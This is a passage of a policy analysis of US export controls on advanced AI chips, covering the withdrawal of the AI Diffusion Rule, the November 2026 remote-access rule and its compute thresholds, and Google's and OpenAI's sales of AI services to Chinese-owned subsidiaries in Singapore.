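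| US policy towards China | US advantage in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US advantage in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter | 17 times | 5 times |

Huang claims that tighter controls make Chinese production grow faster. If he is completely right, so that tight controls lead to quick growth and loose ones to slow growth, America's advantage is fivefold under either policy, and Nvidia has lost sales for nothing. If controls affect Chinese production less than that, America ends up further ahead with them. Rhodium's estimates cover policy towards China, but not caps on countries such as India.

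Computing power is also only one source of China's progress. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from America, including smuggled chips and distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). Anthropic's case for the rule is stronger if a larger share comes from smuggled chips. But tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention. Limits on chip exports would not have prevented it, because a Chinese developer can collect an American model's answers over the internet.

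## The rule's withdrawal and the export rules that followed

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who ran BIS, told its staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The department formally repealed it 18 months later, on 19 November 2026, in a new export rule that also restricts how much computing foreign data centres can rent to Chinese companies.

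### From announcement to repeal

BIS had only promised to rescind the rule, but some lawyers treated the announcement as the repeal itself. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance for Tech*, a law firm's client note dated 23 May 2025, said that BIS had rescinded the rule the week before. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* says more carefully that BIS would publish a notice of rescission in the Federal Register, leave the rule unenforced until then, and issue a replacement "in the future".

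The difference mattered because the rule was already law. It took effect on 13 January 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, and 15 May was only the deadline for complying. Officials can announce in a press release that they will not enforce a regulation, but that does not repeal it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the press release was legally a rule. The AI Diffusion Rule meanwhile stayed in the regulations for another year.

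The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), "formally rescinds" the regulations behind the AI Diffusion Rule and describes this as formalising the announcement of May 2025. The title of an investment newsletter by Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, gives the Federal Register citation.

BIS repealed the caps, the worldwide licence requirement and the controls on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), BIS kept the worldwide reach of its controls on chips made abroad with American technology, as well as a licence exception for chip manufacturing, one of the parts TechNet had wanted to save.

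### The government's reasons and Google's

In May 2025 the department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements. It also said the rule would have harmed "diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks.

Google and the department both objected to the rule's burdens, but Google had complained about those on American cloud providers, while the department meant companies in general. The department's diplomatic objection does not appear in Google's two paragraphs on export controls. It is much closer to Microsoft's earlier argument and to Ruth Porat's complaint that countries would look for an alternative to American technology.

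There is no evidence that Google caused the withdrawal. Oracle, Nvidia, Microsoft and the chip industry's trade association had objected by then, several of them more forcefully than Google. Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from American partners and allies. The department could have reached the same decision even if Google had never written to it.

### What came in between

Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS issued with the announcement. One explained how existing controls could apply to chips used for training AI models, another advised companies on preventing chip diversion, and the third warned about Chinese AI chips. According to Kharon, BIS expected companies to look for hidden Chinese ownership among their customers and to check customers' claims about how they would use the chips. These duties were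 narrower than the caps, but they made sellers do more of the work of finding Chinese buyers.

Kent Walker argues that other countries will turn to China if America restricts its own technology. BIS warned that anyone who used certain Huawei Ascend chips risked violating American export controls, with penalties that could include prison. The government was therefore trying to make the Chinese alternative legally risky, as well as making American chips easier to buy.

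In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications for foreign customers, and the government can support the ones it selects, for example with financing. The packages must still comply with export controls. The program resembles the "strategic approaches to trade and export policies" that Walker had asked for in January.

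By the end of spring 2026, BIS had still not issued the promised replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. It sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had said the withdrawn rule would repeal "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and create a "more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI technology.

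In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy on some chip exports to China, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

When BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, it moved the 2023 licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies to a different section of the regulations, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. BIS later stopped enforcing the rule without repealing it, and companies asked whether the older requirement still applied.

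On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the rollback, BIS confirmed that the licence requirements for advanced chips extend to entities headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the problem as an ambiguity created by the rollback. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) suggested that Chinese companies may have used an 18-month gap to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, though it reported that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap. Any gap was shorter than 18 months, because the guidance came less than 17 months after the AI Diffusion Rule's release. A short notice in May 2025 repealing the new requirements and restoring the old ones would have avoided the confusion.

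### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Like the AI Diffusion Rule, it is an interim final rule. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote the rule and directed the work, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" here means AI, because an executive order changed the government's term.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

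The rule deals first with remote access. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. That position created the remote-access loophole. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing from data centres in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

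The new control works like this:

1. A company is about to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad, or transfer chips that are already there.
2. It knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.
3. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 758 H100-equivalents.
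4. Above that level, the company needs a licence, and BIS decides each application case by case.

The threshold of 758 H100s is low. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, that many chips would need more than ten years to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule's warning to cloud companies would have begun to apply. The new rule therefore applies to much smaller Chinese customers, including those that only want to run finished models. But it no longer treats developers from countries such as Brazil and India as suspect.

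BIS adds up the computing in "linked data centers", so companies cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several sites. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The control also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already provided this much computing to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt.

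Under the second part, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to five countries that BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion": Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The commerce secretary can add other countries. Chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States need no licence under this part, provided the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly.

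BIS also made it harder for chip designers in countries with licence requirements to show that their chips are not advanced AI chips, which affects the factories that make and package them. It threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the committee's statement, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026).

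### What changed for American cloud companies

| | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing a company must keep at home | At least half, for US companies with universal approval | None |
| Chips for a US company's own data centre in Malaysia | Up to 7 per cent of its computing with universal approval; otherwise mostly under the country's cap | No country licence, but monthly reports |
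| Renting chips abroad to a Chinese-owned company | Restrictions mainly on training the most capable models | Licence needed above about 758 H100-equivalents |
| Keeping closed model weights abroad | Licence or exception needed above 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | No equivalent control |

Google's complaint about "undue competitive disadvantages for U.S. companies" has largely lost its basis. An American cloud company can install chips in Malaysia without a country licence, while a French, Japanese or Malaysian competitor needs one. The home-computing requirement, which had favoured French and Japanese companies, is gone. The new exclusion also depends on where a company is headquartered, not its size, so a small American cloud company gets the same treatment as Google.

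The exclusion does not cover every country where Google wants to build. BIS also restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the one that contains Saudi Arabia. Google would probably need a licence to put advanced chips in the Saudi data centres that Harithas mentions, unless another exception applied.

The new rule, like the old one, covers Google's own chips as well as Nvidia's. Google gives the peak speed of its Ironwood chip as 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That equals about 36,900 units of processing performance, more than twice the figure for an H100. A Chinese customer would therefore reach the threshold with access to about 325 Ironwood chips. Google could put these chips in its own Malaysian data centre under the exclusion, but it would need a licence to sell them to a Malaysian company.

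Google's new obligations depend on who its customers are. A cloud company must find out who ultimately owns a customer, measure how much computing its linked sites together provide to Chinese-owned companies, and apply for a licence before exceeding the threshold. The exclusion for American companies in the five countries does not remove these requirements. Measuring this computing could be difficult for Google because large cloud companies design their data centres to share work.

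These duties also apply to foreign cloud companies that use American chips, so they do not repeat the unequal treatment Google complained about. A Chinese cloud company can avoid the duties by using only Chinese chips, but it could have avoided the AI Diffusion Rule the same way.

Google has done the kind of business the new control is meant to restrict. In 2024, Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google Cloud was offering to rent Chinese companies Nvidia chips located outside China. Wiley's account suggests this was legal at the time. But Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes "contestable assertions" in the new rule about the legality of earlier arrangements involving Chinese customers, so cloud companies may have to worry about old contracts too.

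The control applies only when there is an export or a transfer within a foreign country, so it appears to leave Chinese companies free to rent chips in data centres inside the United States. Tang reports that the House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access generally.

### Google's sales to Chinese companies in Singapore

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI were selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both companies confirmed the sales, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. The three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of companies it accuses of working with China's military.

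The sales were legal because export controls applied to particular companies and places, and Singapore was not restricted, as The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) explained. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* described this legality as the problem.

Google replied that its AI products were available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. It also acknowledged that location restrictions were not enough because customers could easily get around them, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report. The headline of Combs (2026), *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries*, quotes Google on its safeguards.

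Google makes a good point about location, but it is also a reason to look at who owns the customer. Anthropic bars Chinese companies and their foreign branches from its leading models, though it admits that the ban is hard to enforce. OpenAI allows Chinese-owned customers in places where it thinks it can monitor them. It told the Financial Times that in June it had cut off users connected to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and had informed the US government. A contract term like Google's helps only if the company can detect customers that break it.

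Google could have made these sales even if the AI Diffusion Rule had not been withdrawn, because the rule would have let foreign customers keep using American models over the internet. The November rule may affect them, because the Singapore subsidiaries have Chinese parent companies and BIS refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power for running models as well as training them. That could include a customer that sends very large numbers of questions to Gemini, Google's AI model, without renting any chips. If BIS reads the rule that way, Google may need a licence for a service it was selling legally in July.

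Since the AI Diffusion Rule's withdrawal, the closest Google appears to have come to discussing export rules in public is its July reply, which was about its own sales. Neither Google nor Walker appears to have commented on the November rule. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.
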